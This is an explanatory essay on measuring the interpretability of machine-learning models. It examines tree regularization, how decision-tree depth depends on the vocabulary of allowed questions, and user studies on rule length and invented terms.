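The experiments compare tree regularization with two standard penalties, L1 (the sum of the weights' absolute values) and L2 (the sum of their squares), neither of which involves trees. The researchers trained networks with many strengths of each penalty and recorded each network's path length and AUC. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

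The first experiment used 500 points in a square, divided into two classes by a parabola. Strong L1 and L2 penalties reduced the network's boundary to a nearly straight line that fitted badly. Tree regularization produced a stepped boundary, because each node in the tree compares one coordinate with a fixed value. At path lengths below 5, the tree-regularized networks had a higher AUC than those trained with L1 or L2 penalties.

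A second artificial task tests whether the surrogate tree recovers a rule that the researchers know. A random process moves between five hidden states and emits a row of zeros and ones at each step. The correct answer is "yes" only if the process is in its first state and the first number is 1. Under a strong penalty, the tree checked whether the first number was 1, the fourth was 1 and the fifth was 0. The tree has no access to the hidden state, but only the first two states can produce a 1 in fourth place, and of those two, only the second can produce a 1 in fifth place. The last two checks are therefore sensible clues to the first state, although they miss it whenever the fourth number is 0.

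The real tasks used records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 patients with HIV, and recordings of 630 English speakers. The networks were recurrent, meaning that they read a sequence of measurements step by step and carry information forward. Wu and colleagues report these gains over the L1 and L2 penalties:

| Prediction | Average path length | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|
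| Outcomes of sepsis | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Low count of CD4 immune cells in HIV | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
| Poor adherence to HIV treatment | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Consonants that stop the air flow, such as "b" | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 |

At the same path length, the regularized network was usually more accurate than a plain decision tree trained directly on the data.

These results show that the penalty reduces path length, as intended. They can't show that people find the networks easier to simulate, because path length is both what the method minimises and the measure of simulatability. L1 and L2 were not designed to reduce path length.

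Fidelity, the share of test cases on which the tree and the network agree, ranged from 81% for death in hospital to 93% for several other outcomes. These figures are hard to judge without a baseline. If a network predicts "no" for 90 of 100 patients, a tree that always predicts "no" has a fidelity of 90%. Wu and colleagues don't give this baseline beside their fidelity figures, and several of their outcomes, such as death, may be uncommon enough for it to matter.

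### A separate tree for each group of patients

A single tree may have to be large because different rules apply to different cases. Doctors in intensive care, for example, treat low-risk and high-risk patients differently. The regional version of the method divides the inputs into groups in advance and trains one network so that a separate short tree can imitate it in each group.

The obvious penalty is the sum of the groups' path lengths, but training could reduce that sum by giving everyone in an easy group the same answer, which needs a tree with no questions, while the tree for a harder group stayed complex. Wu and colleagues point out that a clinician who sorts patients by severity could end up with a model that ignores one of the groups. Path length was still measured correctly, but training had shortened the tree in a way that was of no use to the reader, which is a risk when optimising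 any proxy.

They therefore penalised only the group with the longest average path. This protected the simple groups but made training about nine times longer, because two groups would take turns at being the most complex. The final version penalises a few of the most complex groups at once. On an artificial task with five regions, designed so that each had its own rule, the results were:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Average path length within a region |
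|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Regional, sum of all path lengths | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Regional, most complex regions only | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The single tree was the shortest but reduced accuracy. The regional version also did best at low path lengths on four standard datasets and did well on the medical records. Its fidelity averaged 89% across these six datasets.

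Regional regularization reintroduces human concepts. Wu and colleagues say people must be able to understand the groups to know which tree applies. For the medical tasks, they followed doctors' suggestions to group patients by organ failure, hospital unit or the state of their immune system. For the four standard datasets, a clustering program chose the groups, so a reader might not recognise them, even though the path lengths look equally good.

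Images raise a similar difficulty. The researchers thought people couldn't simulate a tree of questions about single pixels, however short it was, so they built trees from the average brightness of rectangular patches. They acknowledge that patches probably wouldn't be enough for anything more complex than the small images of digits and clothing they tested.

### What the doctors said

The evidence from people consists of comments by a few specialists. A sepsis expert told Wu and colleagues that the trees helped him understand what the models might be doing and decide whether to trust them. He found it sensible that the tree for mechanical ventilation used measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital surprised him because it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some patients with organ failure a low one. His surprise led to suggestions about what the data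 had left out. For the regional version, an intensive-care specialist examined nine trees and asked for the effect of oxygen to appear higher up in one of them. Wu and colleagues report that an HIV specialist could simulate the model's logic.

This is reasonable evidence that doctors can find fault with a model by reading a small tree in terms they know. It isn't evidence about path length, because the papers describe no experiment in which doctors predicted outputs from trees with different path lengths, and no measurement of their speed or errors. The one comparison they report concerned the trees' content, which path length doesn't measure. The HIV specialist saw two trees for the same high-risk group, one from a regularized network and one trained directly on the data. He preferred the first because its questions captured more genetic information about the virus, which he could use to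 reason about drug resistance.

The researchers have also changed their view of what path length is readable. In 2017 they described trees with path lengths of up to 25 as small enough to simulate by hand. In 2021 they thought that 10 might be manageable, and that anything beyond 20 would be extremely hard, if not impossible, to understand. They report no experiment with readers to support either limit. The difference matters because two of the four gains in the table above occur mostly or entirely at path lengths beyond 20. Yet researchers still use tree size as a stand-in for readability, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* did in 2026.

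### A tree that is too short

Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, wanted the same result from a simpler penalty. They got usable results from tree regularization on only three of eight datasets, possibly because it uses two networks, which have many settings to adjust. On those three, it took 30 to 70 times as long as their own method.

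Their penalty needs no tree during training and has two parts. The L1 part pushes most weights to zero. A unit with only one non-zero input weight depends on a single input, so a tree can reproduce its boundary with a single question. The orthogonal part discourages units from duplicating each other. It multiplies two units' lists of weights item by item, adds the results and pushes the sum towards zero. The lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 0, while (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) give 0.9 and are penalized. After training, the researchers fit a tree to the network's answers and measure its average path length. On the real datasets, their networks generally combined accuracy with short trees at least as well as networks with the other penalties, but tree regularization was clearly better on the parabola.

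Schaaf and colleagues compare two trees from networks trained to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, using a dataset that describes 8,124 mushrooms by 22 characteristics. The first tree has an average path length of 1 and tests only whether the mushroom has no odour. The second has an average path length of 6.1 and shows which combinations of characteristics lead to each answer, with the more important characteristics near the top. Schaaf and colleagues judge the second more comprehensible despite its longer paths, because a reader can conclude almost nothing about the model from the first.

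The example is limited as evidence because the two trees imitate different networks. If the first network decides by odour alone, the one-question tree describes it completely, and a reader can simulate the network perfectly. A similar mushroom network agreed with its tree, which had a path length of 1.4, on practically every test case. A reader learns little about mushrooms from the short tree, though it may describe a crude model of them almost completely. Path length could therefore still track simulatability here without tracking how much a reader learns. The researchers also judged the two trees themselves, and they recommend detailed user studies with different groups, including experts.

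They also found that shorter trees may vary more between training runs. For each of several penalty strengths, they trained ten networks from different random starting weights and counted the test cases on which all ten trees gave the same answer. For records of *Titanic* passengers, the trees all agreed on practically every case at a path length of 4.7 but on only 70% at 2.4. The pattern was less regular for other datasets, and Wu and colleagues report the opposite for their artificial sequences, where seven of ten runs with a strong penalty produced trees with exactly the same structure. But they also say in their 2019 paper that repeated runs of the single-tree method often settled on different solutions, which made it unreliable until they improved the training. A reader who sees only one short tree can't tell whether another run would have produced a different explanation.

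### Reading the tree instead of the network

A readable tree helps only if it describes the network. The forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* presents tree regularization as one way training could favour models that people can understand, and comments below the post raise three objections.

The post's writer concedes that a person with the tree simulates the tree and can only approximate the network. A commenter asks what happens if something goes wrong in one of the 10–15% of cases where the two disagree. The writer has no ready answer, but says that the penalty is meant to make the network itself easier to inspect, and that the tree need not stand in for it. That claim is different from simulatability, and none of the experiments with tree regularization tests it. Wu and colleagues offer a more practical reply, which is to run the tree and the network side by side and take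 extra care when their answers differ. This identifies the cases that the tree doesn't explain, but provides no explanation for them. Even when the two agree, the tree can reach its answer for a different reason and then diverge from the network on unfamiliar inputs.

The second objection is about the size of the tree. The writer agrees that large trees are much less interpretable than small ones, but points out that the method penalises them heavily. A commenter replies that any reasonably accurate tree for a hard task, such as image classification, will be large even with the penalty. The medical and speech experiments suggest that this is right for at least some tasks. On the speech recordings, Wu and colleagues could reduce the path length only from 60 to 30 before losing too much accuracy, and they accept that 30 is still not interpretable. Dividing the inputs into groups helps if the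 task is made up of several simple tasks. This is plausible for patients with different levels of risk, but less so for speech.

In the same discussion, the writer asks why anyone should keep the network if the tree is good enough, and answers that a network might perform better while the penalty supplies an understandable interpretation, although the writer doesn't think tree regularization achieves this yet. But the network's advantage in accuracy comes entirely from cases in which the tree gives a different answer. Suppose they agree on 90 patients out of 100, and the network is right about seven of the other ten and the tree about three. The network is then four percentage points more accurate, but only because of patients for whom the tree doesn't describe the network's decision. In their 2021 paper, Wu and colleagues hope that the network will go beyond the tree on difficult cases,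 but those are often the cases in which a doctor most needs an explanation.

One commenter suggests using the network only to train a better tree, then using the tree alone. The 2021 paper offers some support for this. In predicting which intensive-care patients received drugs to raise their blood pressure, trees that imitated regularized networks did better at low path lengths than trees trained directly on the data. A hospital that used such a tree alone would give up the network's extra accuracy, but its doctors could follow the actual decision procedure for every patient.

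## Why tree depth depends on which questions the tree may ask

Wu and colleagues built trees from patches of an image rather than single pixels. This choice also affected the path lengths they measured, because the available questions limit how short a tree can be. Depth has the same weakness, since a classification that needs ten questions from one vocabulary (the set of questions allowed in a tree) may need only one from another. Bressan and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of interpretability.

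### Three possible cases

Their theorem concerns a yes-or-no classification c, such as the outputs of a neural network, and a vocabulary H, such as every question of the form "is this measurement above that value?". A tree's error is the probability that it disagrees with c on an input drawn from the data. Complexity is then

the smallest depth of any tree that uses only questions from H and has an error of at most ε.

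This number depends on c, H, ε and the distribution of the data. The main result requires H to be simple, meaning that it has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the questions can divide in every possible way. Straight lines can divide the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways but can't divide any set of four points in the plane in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3.

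For every classification and every such vocabulary, exactly one of these statements is true:

- **Not approximable.** For some distribution of the data, there is a level of error that no tree can get down to, however deep it is.
- **Approximable but not interpretable.** Some finite tree reaches any chosen error on any distribution. But no formula that gives a depth for each ε is sufficient for every distribution, even if it only has to work once ε is small enough.
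- **Uniformly interpretable.** There is a number κ, fixed by c and H, such that trees of depth κ or less can reach any error above zero on any distribution.

Bressan and colleagues illustrate the cases with a disc in the plane. A tree that may only use vertical lines can't separate the disc's centre from a point directly above it and outside the disc. If half the data lie at each of these two points, every such tree is wrong half the time, so the disc is not approximable with vertical lines. With straight lines at any angle, trees can approximate the disc as closely as we like, but the depth they need grows without limit as the data become more concentrated near its edge.

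The disc becomes uniformly interpretable if we ignore points in a thin ring just outside it, because we can then draw a polygon around the disc with its edges inside the ring. If the ring is a tenth as wide as the disc's radius, an octagon is enough, and eight questions, one for each side, classify every remaining point correctly. Allowing questions about curves also makes the disc uniformly interpretable, without ignoring any points. *Proper decision trees* (2025) also considers trees whose questions use curves defined by degree-two polynomials. A circle is such a curve, so a single question reproduces the disc exactly.

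### Why there is no fourth case

Bressan and colleagues rule out intermediate cases, such as a depth that grows slowly as the permitted error shrinks. They do this by considering trees that do only slightly better than guessing, with an error of, say, 40%.

Suppose that no single depth is enough to reach 40% error on every distribution. Then for any depth, some distribution needs a deeper tree. Given any formula for a sufficient depth at each error, we can make it fail by mixing such distributions with weights of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. A tree with an overall error of 5% can be wrong on at most 40% of the part with weight one-eighth, since 1/8 × 40% = 5%. For that part, we choose a distribution that needs a deeper tree to reach 40% error than the formula gives for 5%. We do the same for each smaller part, with a correspondingly smaller overall error, so the formula fails at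 errors as small as we like, and c is not interpretable.

Suppose instead that some depth d is enough to reach 40% error on every distribution. For any finite set of points, von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees a weighted collection of depth-d trees in which, at each point, at most 40% of the weight belongs to trees that are wrong, so a weighted majority vote is right at every point. Because the VC dimension is finite, a vote among r trees is enough, where r does not depend on the data or the accuracy wanted. Attaching a copy of the next tree to each leaf of the previous one produces a single tree that takes the vote and has a depth of at most r × d. A large enough sample of points represents the whole distribution to within ε, so the same depth is enough for the whole distribution.

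Even a weak bound on depth therefore implies a constant bound. For vocabularies with infinite VC dimension, however, Bressan and colleagues prove only that depth grows no faster than the logarithm of 1/ε, and they leave open whether a constant bound holds.

### What the theorem implies about readers

Bressan and colleagues report no test on people, and they leave the user to decide how deep a tree can be and still count as interpretable. The theorem separates limited depth from unlimited depth, but κ may be any number. Every classification of images with 10,000 black-or-white pixels is uniformly interpretable in terms of single pixels, because a tree of depth 10,000 can check every pixel and always be right. A reader needs to know whether the depth is closer to 5 or to 50, which the theorem doesn't establish.

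It also gives no reason to prefer depth to other measures. Bressan and colleagues show that the same three cases exist for any measure that meets a few conditions on how complexity grows when questions are combined, including the size of a logical circuit. They note that a measure scoring every tree as zero also meets these conditions, although the result would be of no interest.

### A slanted boundary

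A simple example shows how much the vocabulary matters. Points are spread evenly over a unit square, and a tree must decide whether a point's horizontal coordinate x₁ exceeds its vertical coordinate x₂. The correct boundary is the diagonal x₁ = x₂, but the tree may only compare one coordinate at a time with a fixed value, as in "is x₁ above 0.5?".

One obvious tree halves the range of each coordinate k times, which takes 2k questions and divides the square into a grid of 2<sup>k</sup> × 2<sup>k</sup> cells. Cells away from the diagonal are entirely correct. The diagonal cuts 2<sup>k</sup> cells in half, and whichever answer the tree gives there is wrong for half the cell. Each cell has an area of 1/4<sup>k</sup>, so the total error is

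2<sup>k</sup> × 1/4<sup>k</sup> × 1/2 = 1/2<sup>k+1</sup>.

A tree of depth d can do better than the grid by using its first d − 1 questions to cut the square into narrow columns and its last to split each column at the height where the diagonal crosses the column's middle. Its error is then 1/2<sup>d+1</sup>.

| Tree | Depth | Share of the square misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 6 | 6.25% |
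| Grid | 10 | 1.56% |
| Columns | 6 | 0.78% |
| Columns | 10 | 0.05% |
| "Is x₁ greater than x₂?" | 1 | 0% |

No tree of single-coordinate questions is exact, because its leaves are rectangles and the boundary is slanted. The small errors in the table also depend on the points being evenly spread. Suppose the data are 1,000 pairs of points along the diagonal, with one point of each pair just above it and the other just below. A tree of depth 6 has at most 63 questions, each of which can separate at most one pair. In at least 937 pairs, both points therefore get the same answer, which is wrong for one of them, so the tree is wrong about at least 937 of the 2,000 points, or about 47%. A tree of any fixed depth fails in the same way if there are enough pairs. The diagonal is therefore approximable but not interpretable with single-coordinate questions, and it becomes uniformly interpretable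 with κ = 1 if the tree may compare the coordinates.

In *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg let each question compare a weighted sum of measurements with a cut-off, so that a tree can use slanted boundaries instead of a "staircase-like structure". They call a tree smaller if it has fewer leaves, but add in a footnote that a smaller tree may still contain more information because each question is more complex. By their formulas, single-measurement questions can divide 100 examples with ten measurements each in at most 1,000 different ways, while slanted questions can divide them in up to 1.8 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Specifying one of these divisions therefore takes about 10 bits for a single-measurement question and up to 54 for a slanted one. A slanted question can hold more information than five single-measurement questions, but it adds only 1 to the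 depth.

How hard a tree is for a reader to understand also depends on what the measurements mean. A tree whose only question is "Is income greater than spending?" has a depth of 1, and so does a tree whose only question is "Is 0.31 × age + 0.07 × pulse above 24?", but only the first question is natural.

### Parity

The diagonal needs unlimited depth only because its inputs are continuous, but the choice of questions also affects depth when inputs are yes-or-no. Yeh and colleagues' model computes parity, which is whether an odd number of its bits are ones. With ten bits, a tree that asks about one bit at a time needs a depth of 10 and has 1,024 leaves. *A Strong Direct Sum Theorem for Distributional Query Complexity* (2024) proves that if all inputs are equally likely, any leaf where the tree stops earlier is wrong exactly half the time.

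The rule "an odd number of ones" is short to state, but a decision tree that tests one bit at a time needs a depth of 10 and 1,024 leaves to apply it to ten bits. Complexity theorists also study parity decision trees, which *Parity Decision Tree Complexity is Greater Than Granularity* (2018) defines as trees that may ask for the parity of any chosen subset of the bits. A tree of this kind needs a depth of only 1. Neither depth describes a reader's work well, because the tree with 1,024 leaves makes the rule look much harder to state than it is, and a depth of 1 doesn't reflect that the reader must still look at all ten bits.

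The short phrase also helps only people who think of the inputs as ones and zeros. In a classic experiment, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins asked participants to learn how eight objects were sorted into two groups. As *A boundedly rational model for category learning* explains, the objects differed in three two-valued features, such as colour, size and shape, and there were six kinds of sorting rule. One was parity, under which an object might belong to group A if an odd number of the words "black", "large" and "square" applied to it. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, which repeated the experiment online, suggests that people might learn this rule best by memorising the objects. *Learning Type I and Type II regularities* calls the problem unstructured, even though a mathematician can state the rule in one phrase.

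### One question about one neuron

A shallow tree can also be useless to a reader. For example, a network that examines pictures of moles might have one neuron whose value is above 0.5 for exactly the pictures the network labels "malignant". A tree that uses the question "is neuron 217 above 0.5?" has a depth of 1 and perfect fidelity. But a reader who has only the picture can't answer that question, and the tree doesn't show her what in the picture led to the label. She might find out by studying many pictures that activate the neuron, but depth doesn't measure that work.

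Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, make the same point about a linear model with few inputs. If those inputs are complex features from another model, the linear model's structure is still transparent, but the reader can't interpret the model. They also argue that even a small tree is interpretable only to someone who knows how trees work and is familiar with the subject of the data. This is a position paper's argument, not an experimental result, but the neuron example is hard to explain without accepting it.

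A tree can be even less informative. To show that uniform interpretability can occur, Bressan and colleagues choose c from among the questions in H. If H contains the question "does the network label this picture malignant?", a tree of depth 1 reproduces the network perfectly. Their requirement that H be simple doesn't exclude this, because a vocabulary with only one question has a VC dimension of 0, the lowest possible, however incomprehensible the question is.

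### Who chooses the vocabulary

These examples support an argument about what depth can show:

1. Depth is defined only relative to a vocabulary, because it counts questions from a permitted set.
2. Changing the vocabulary can change the depth of the same classification from 10 to 1, or from unlimited to 1.
3. The model doesn't determine the vocabulary. Every yes-or-no model has a depth of 1 in some vocabulary, so somebody has to decide which questions to allow.
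4. A shallow tree helps a reader only if she can answer its questions and knows what they mean.

A low depth is therefore evidence of human understanding only if the reader also understands the vocabulary of the tree's questions. A computer can calculate the depth without human input, but it can't determine from the depth whether the reader understands that vocabulary.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute, since one could say that a model's raw inputs are a neutral vocabulary that nobody has to choose. Raw inputs work well for a hospital record, but only because people decided to record blood pressure and age, which doctors understand. Studies of robots likewise often rely on state variables that people chose, such as positions and speeds. Raw pixels are a poor vocabulary for a reader, as Wu and colleagues recognised.

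Researchers often mention a tree's size without stating which questions it may ask. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) calls trees inherently interpretable "provided they are of reasonable size". *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) ties interpretability to the number of features, the number of nodes and the maximum depth. All three numbers stay the same if we replace a simple question about a feature with a convoluted one about the same feature.

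### Comparing trees in a fixed vocabulary

A defender of depth can reply that it is still useful for comparing models that use the same vocabulary. If two trees use the same measurements and doctors understand them all, a tree of depth 3 needs fewer measurements in the worst case than a tree of depth 8. Depth also limits how long an explanation has to be, since the answers along the route to a decision are enough to justify it. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) uses a fixed limit on the size of explanations as its criterion for interpretability, and notes that trees of small bounded depth are the only commonly used models that meet it.

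Shepard's six problems offer some support, because they all used the same features. According to *Bidirectional Influences of Information Sampling and Concept Learning*, people's initial error rate closely reflects how many features they must consider. It is lowest when one feature determines the group (tree depth 1), higher for an either-or rule with two features (depth 2), higher again for three intermediate problems, and highest for parity (depth 3).

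Depth never reverses this order, but it misses some of the differences. One of the intermediate problems can be solved by asking about colour first, then about size if the object is black and shape if it is white. That tree has a depth of 2, as does the tree for the either-or rule, yet people generally find this problem harder than the either-or rule. The other two intermediate problems have a depth of 3, the same as parity, but people find them easier than parity. The participants were also learning rules from examples, which is a different task from following a finished tree.

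The defender can also point out that changing the vocabulary sometimes has only a limited effect on depth. If each question in the new vocabulary can be answered by a tree of depth at most m in the old one, then translating a tree back into the old vocabulary multiplies its depth by at most m, a fact Bressan and colleagues use. For parity questions about ten bits, m is 10. The diagonal has no such limit, because no finite tree of single-coordinate questions can answer "is x₁ greater than x₂?" exactly.

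But even a limited effect can reverse a comparison. Suppose one model computes the parity of ten bits and another answers "yes" only if the first two bits are both ones. With single-bit questions, their trees have depths 10 and 2, so the second model is simpler. Allowing parity questions changes the depths to 1 and 2, which makes the first model simpler. The defender's reply therefore holds only if the vocabulary stays fixed during the comparison. An algorithm that can invent new questions to make its trees shallower breaks that condition, and the reader has to learn each new term.

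## Testing rule length and new terms on people

Experimenters can measure how much new terms slow readers down. Lage, Chen and colleagues did this with decision sets, which are lists of independent if-then rules, in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019). They wanted to know which kinds of complexity a training penalty should target. Their technical report on the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), notes that it wasn't clear whether designers should first reduce a tree's number of questions or its average path length.

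### Rules about aliens

Participants read that a machine-learning system had studied a group of aliens. In the recipe setting, it had learned which foods each alien liked in which situations, and in the clinical setting, which drugs treated each alien's symptoms. The rules had the same logical structure in both settings, but a mistake in the clinical one was meant to feel more serious. Because the stories were about aliens, participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about medicine or food. A dictionary on the screen listed the items in each category, such as bagels, rice and pasta for "grains".

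The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble those that a program might learn. Some rule sets contained cognitive chunks. Doshi-Velez and Kim had used this phrase for any basic unit of an explanation, but here it means a combination of conditions that may recur in the rules, either under a name of its own or spelled out each time. An earlier study by the same group, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, gives an example in which "windy" means that the alien is checking the news or coughing. A short rule set built around that term might look like this:

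- checking the news or coughing → windy
- windy and laughing → vegetables or spices
- snowing and grumpy → dairy and candy
- weekend and windy → fruit and grains

Without the defined term, the same rules are:

- (checking the news or coughing) and laughing → vegetables or spices
- snowing and grumpy → dairy and candy
- weekend and (checking the news or coughing) → fruit and grains

Suppose the alien is coughing and it is the weekend. With the first version, the reader finds "coughing" in the top rule, concludes that it is windy, and then looks for a rule that matches both "weekend" and "windy". With the second version, she can go straight to the last rule. Both versions lead to fruit and grains. The real questions were somewhat harder because they involved three observations.

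Each participant had three kinds of task:

- **Simulation:** choose a meal that the rules say will satisfy the alien.
- **Verification:** decide whether a suggested meal, such as an apple and a bagel, will satisfy it.
- **Counterfactual:** decide whether the alien's satisfaction with the meal would change if one observation were different. If "laughing" replaced "weekend" in the example, it would, because the alien would now want vegetables or spices.

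The researchers ran three experiments in each setting. The first varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each rule's output (2 or 5). The second varied the number of chunks (1, 3 or 5) and whether they were named or spelled out. The third varied how many times the conditions that mattered appeared in the rules, from two to five. Each person took part in only one experiment and answered 12 to 18 questions. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second.

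Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 900 in all, and paid them $3 for about 19 minutes' work. Everyone had up to two sets of three practice questions. The researchers excluded people who didn't get all three questions right in at least one set, along with six who spent more than five minutes on a single question. That left 367 people, or 41%. The exclusions removed workers who were clicking through for the money, but probably also people who find logical rules difficult, whom complexity may affect most.

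### Slower answers, but no clear loss of accuracy

The table shows how each change affected the time people took to reach a correct answer. Lage and colleagues give p-values but no confidence intervals for these effects, so the ranges in brackets are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the effects and their p-values.

| Change to the rule set | Clinical: change in seconds | Recipe: change in seconds |
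|---|---|---|
| One more chunk | +6.0 (4.2 to 7.9) | +5.9 (4.5 to 7.3) |
| Chunks spelled out instead of named | −13.0 (−19.0 to −7.0) | −7.9 (−12.4 to −3.5) |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 (1.2 to 3.5) | +1.6 (0.1 to 3.1) |
| One more rule | +1.2 (0.6 to 1.7) | +1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | +1.9 (−1.3 to 5.1) | +0.9 (−1.5 to 3.2) |

After correction for the many tests, both chunk effects were significant in both settings, and repetition was significant in neither. The number of rules and the length of the output were significant in only one setting. The paper's tables show that this was the clinical setting, but the recipe setting is given in its text.

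None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a drop from 90% correct to 85%, or a small improvement, when the number of chunks rises from one to five. Accuracy did differ between tasks. Based on estimates from the size experiments, someone who answered 95% of simulation questions correctly would answer only about 80% of counterfactual questions correctly.

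Lage and colleagues think that difficult rules mostly made participants slower, rather than less accurate, because they were told to put accuracy first. In the pilot studies, participants who had to answer quickly made many more mistakes because they guessed when time was running out. Rules that only slow down a reader with plenty of time might therefore cause mistakes when the reader has to hurry.

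Slower answers don't always mean poorer understanding. In the 2018 study, which recruited 600 people and used only verification questions, each extra chunk added 4.6 seconds to response time in the clinical setting and 8.4 in the recipe setting. Yet people answered more accurately when there were more chunks, and the increase was significant in the clinical setting. Extra rules also slowed people down but made them less accurate. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity make readers think more carefully, while others just cause errors. The 2019 experiments didn't reproduce the gain in accuracy, so it may have been specific to the earlier questions.

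Participants also rated how hard each rule set was to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). Going from one chunk to five added 0.7 points in the clinical setting and 1.0 in the recipe setting, while going from 2 rules to 10 added 0.4 in both. Repetition had no significant effect. The ratings broadly agree with the response times, but they aren't fully independent evidence. Everyone received the same fee, so slower questions paid less per minute, which may have made people dislike them.

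### What the ranking compares

Lage and colleagues conclude that new chunks slow readers the most, followed by size and then repetition. Over the ranges they tested, times differed by about 20 seconds for chunks, 10 for size and at most a few for repetition. The order was the same in all three tasks and both settings. Algorithms for learning decision sets had often penalised overlap between rules, which amounts to penalising repetition. The researchers recommend paying more attention to length and to whether and how a model introduces new concepts.

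The figure of six seconds per chunk averages over named and spelled-out chunks, so it doesn't isolate the time a new name adds. Even a spelled-out chunk adds logic, and the researchers designed the questions so that participants had to work through every chunk to find the answer. In the size experiment, readers could often skip an extra rule. The comparison is therefore partly between a longer chain of reasoning and a longer text. In a tree, these correspond to path length and total size, so the result gives some indirect support to Wu and colleagues' decision to penalise path length.

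Comparing named chunks with spelled-out ones is a better test of names, since the logic is the same in both. The named versions took 8 to 13 seconds longer, although the researchers had expected names to save time. Each name adds a line for its definition, three on average, but at the size experiment's rate of about one second per rule, those lines would account for only three or four seconds. The rest may come from having to find a definition, remember its result and look for the name elsewhere. Lage and colleagues suggest that definitions may make the rules harder to scan, or that people may prefer to settle a question in one long line rather than two short ones. They leave testing these explanations to later experiments.

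The evidence for ranking size above repetition is weaker. The intervals for repetition include zero, but also effects larger than that of an extra rule. In the 2018 study, each repetition added more than two seconds in both settings, and the increase was significant for recipes.

Later researchers sometimes overgeneralize the findings. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) write that the study showed cognitive complexity predicts users' performance better than model size alone. That is a fair summary for response time but not for accuracy, on which neither had a significant effect.

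### How a definition can lower depth

The same alien shows how new terms can affect tree depth. Under the last rule, a tree that uses only the original observations needs up to three questions to determine whether the alien gets fruit and grains: whether it is the weekend, whether the alien is checking the news, and whether the alien is coughing. Allowing the question "is it windy?" reduces the depth from 3 to 2. But the reader still has to find out whether the alien is checking the news or coughing to apply the definition of "windy", and depth doesn't count that work.

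If people read trees as they read decision sets, the shallower tree would take them longer. This is only a prediction, because Lage and colleagues tested only rules, and most experiments on trees have addressed other questions. Still, minimising size without limiting new terms could make trees slower to read. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, reports that researchers assess trees by depth, number of nodes or number of leaves, and describes smaller explanations as generally easier to understand. In the example, defining "windy" improves all three measures. Researchers have since used similar measures to score robot controllers, where the same problem can arise.

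A possible remedy is to replace each invented question with the questions in its definition before measuring depth. Both trees would then have a depth of 3, so an algorithm could not lower the measured depth by moving questions into definitions. But this treats the named and spelled-out versions as equally easy, and Lage and colleagues' participants did not find them equally easy. It also counts a term the reader already knows as several questions. Such a reader treats "does the patient have a fever?" as one question, even if a program defines fever by several measurements.

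### When a new term saves effort

There are good reasons to expect the opposite, that a well-chosen concept makes an explanation easier. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that defining a new unit and then using it in the explanation could limit how much a person has to process at once. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind, but that a single item can be complex. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA if the reader already knows the three agencies, but someone who had never heard of them would have three new things to learn.

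A standard example of compression comes from inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning in which programs learn logical rules. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) describes a program that is given only facts about who is whose mother or father and has to learn what a grandparent is. Without a new term, it needs four rules: a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother and a father's father. If it invents the term "parent", it needs two rules to define the term and a third to define a grandparent as a parent's parent. The difference grows with each added generation. "Great-grandparent" needs eight rules without the invented term and still only three with it.

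A name shortens a text only if the text uses it often enough. Suppose a combination of k conditions appears n times. Spelling it out each time takes k × n terms. Naming it takes k + 1 + n terms, with k for the definition, one for the name itself, and one for each use. "Windy" has two conditions, so if it appears twice, spelling it out takes 4 terms and naming it takes 5. If it appears ten times, spelling it out takes 20 terms and naming it takes 13.

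Each named chunk in the 2019 experiments appeared only twice after its definition. With two uses, a name shortens the text only if it replaces at least four conditions. Participants also had to learn new definitions for every question, because each question concerned a different alien with its own rules, whereas a doctor who uses the same model every day learns its terms only once. Lage and colleagues suggest testing more familiar concepts and more frequent use.

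A poorly chosen name, such as "windy" for checking the news or coughing, can also confuse people. Programs that invent concepts often give them no real name, and *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) notes that placeholders such as "inv" make it hard to understand what a concept is for.

Cates, Yunik and Feitelson (2021), in *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*, separated the effect of breaking up an expression from the effect of naming its parts. They showed 113 people, most of them experienced programmers, six short mathematical functions. Each function had three versions: one compound expression, the same expression broken into parts with meaningless names such as "tmp1", and the same parts with meaningful names such as "mean". Participants had to give each function a name that described what it did.

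Intermediate terms with meaningful names significantly improved understanding, compared with the compound expression, for only one function, which tests whether a triangle has a right angle. People also found this function the hardest in its compound form. For two other functions, meaningless names seemed to make understanding slightly worse. Cates and colleagues conclude that programmers should generally use intermediate terms, since it is hard to predict what others will find difficult, but only if they can name them well.

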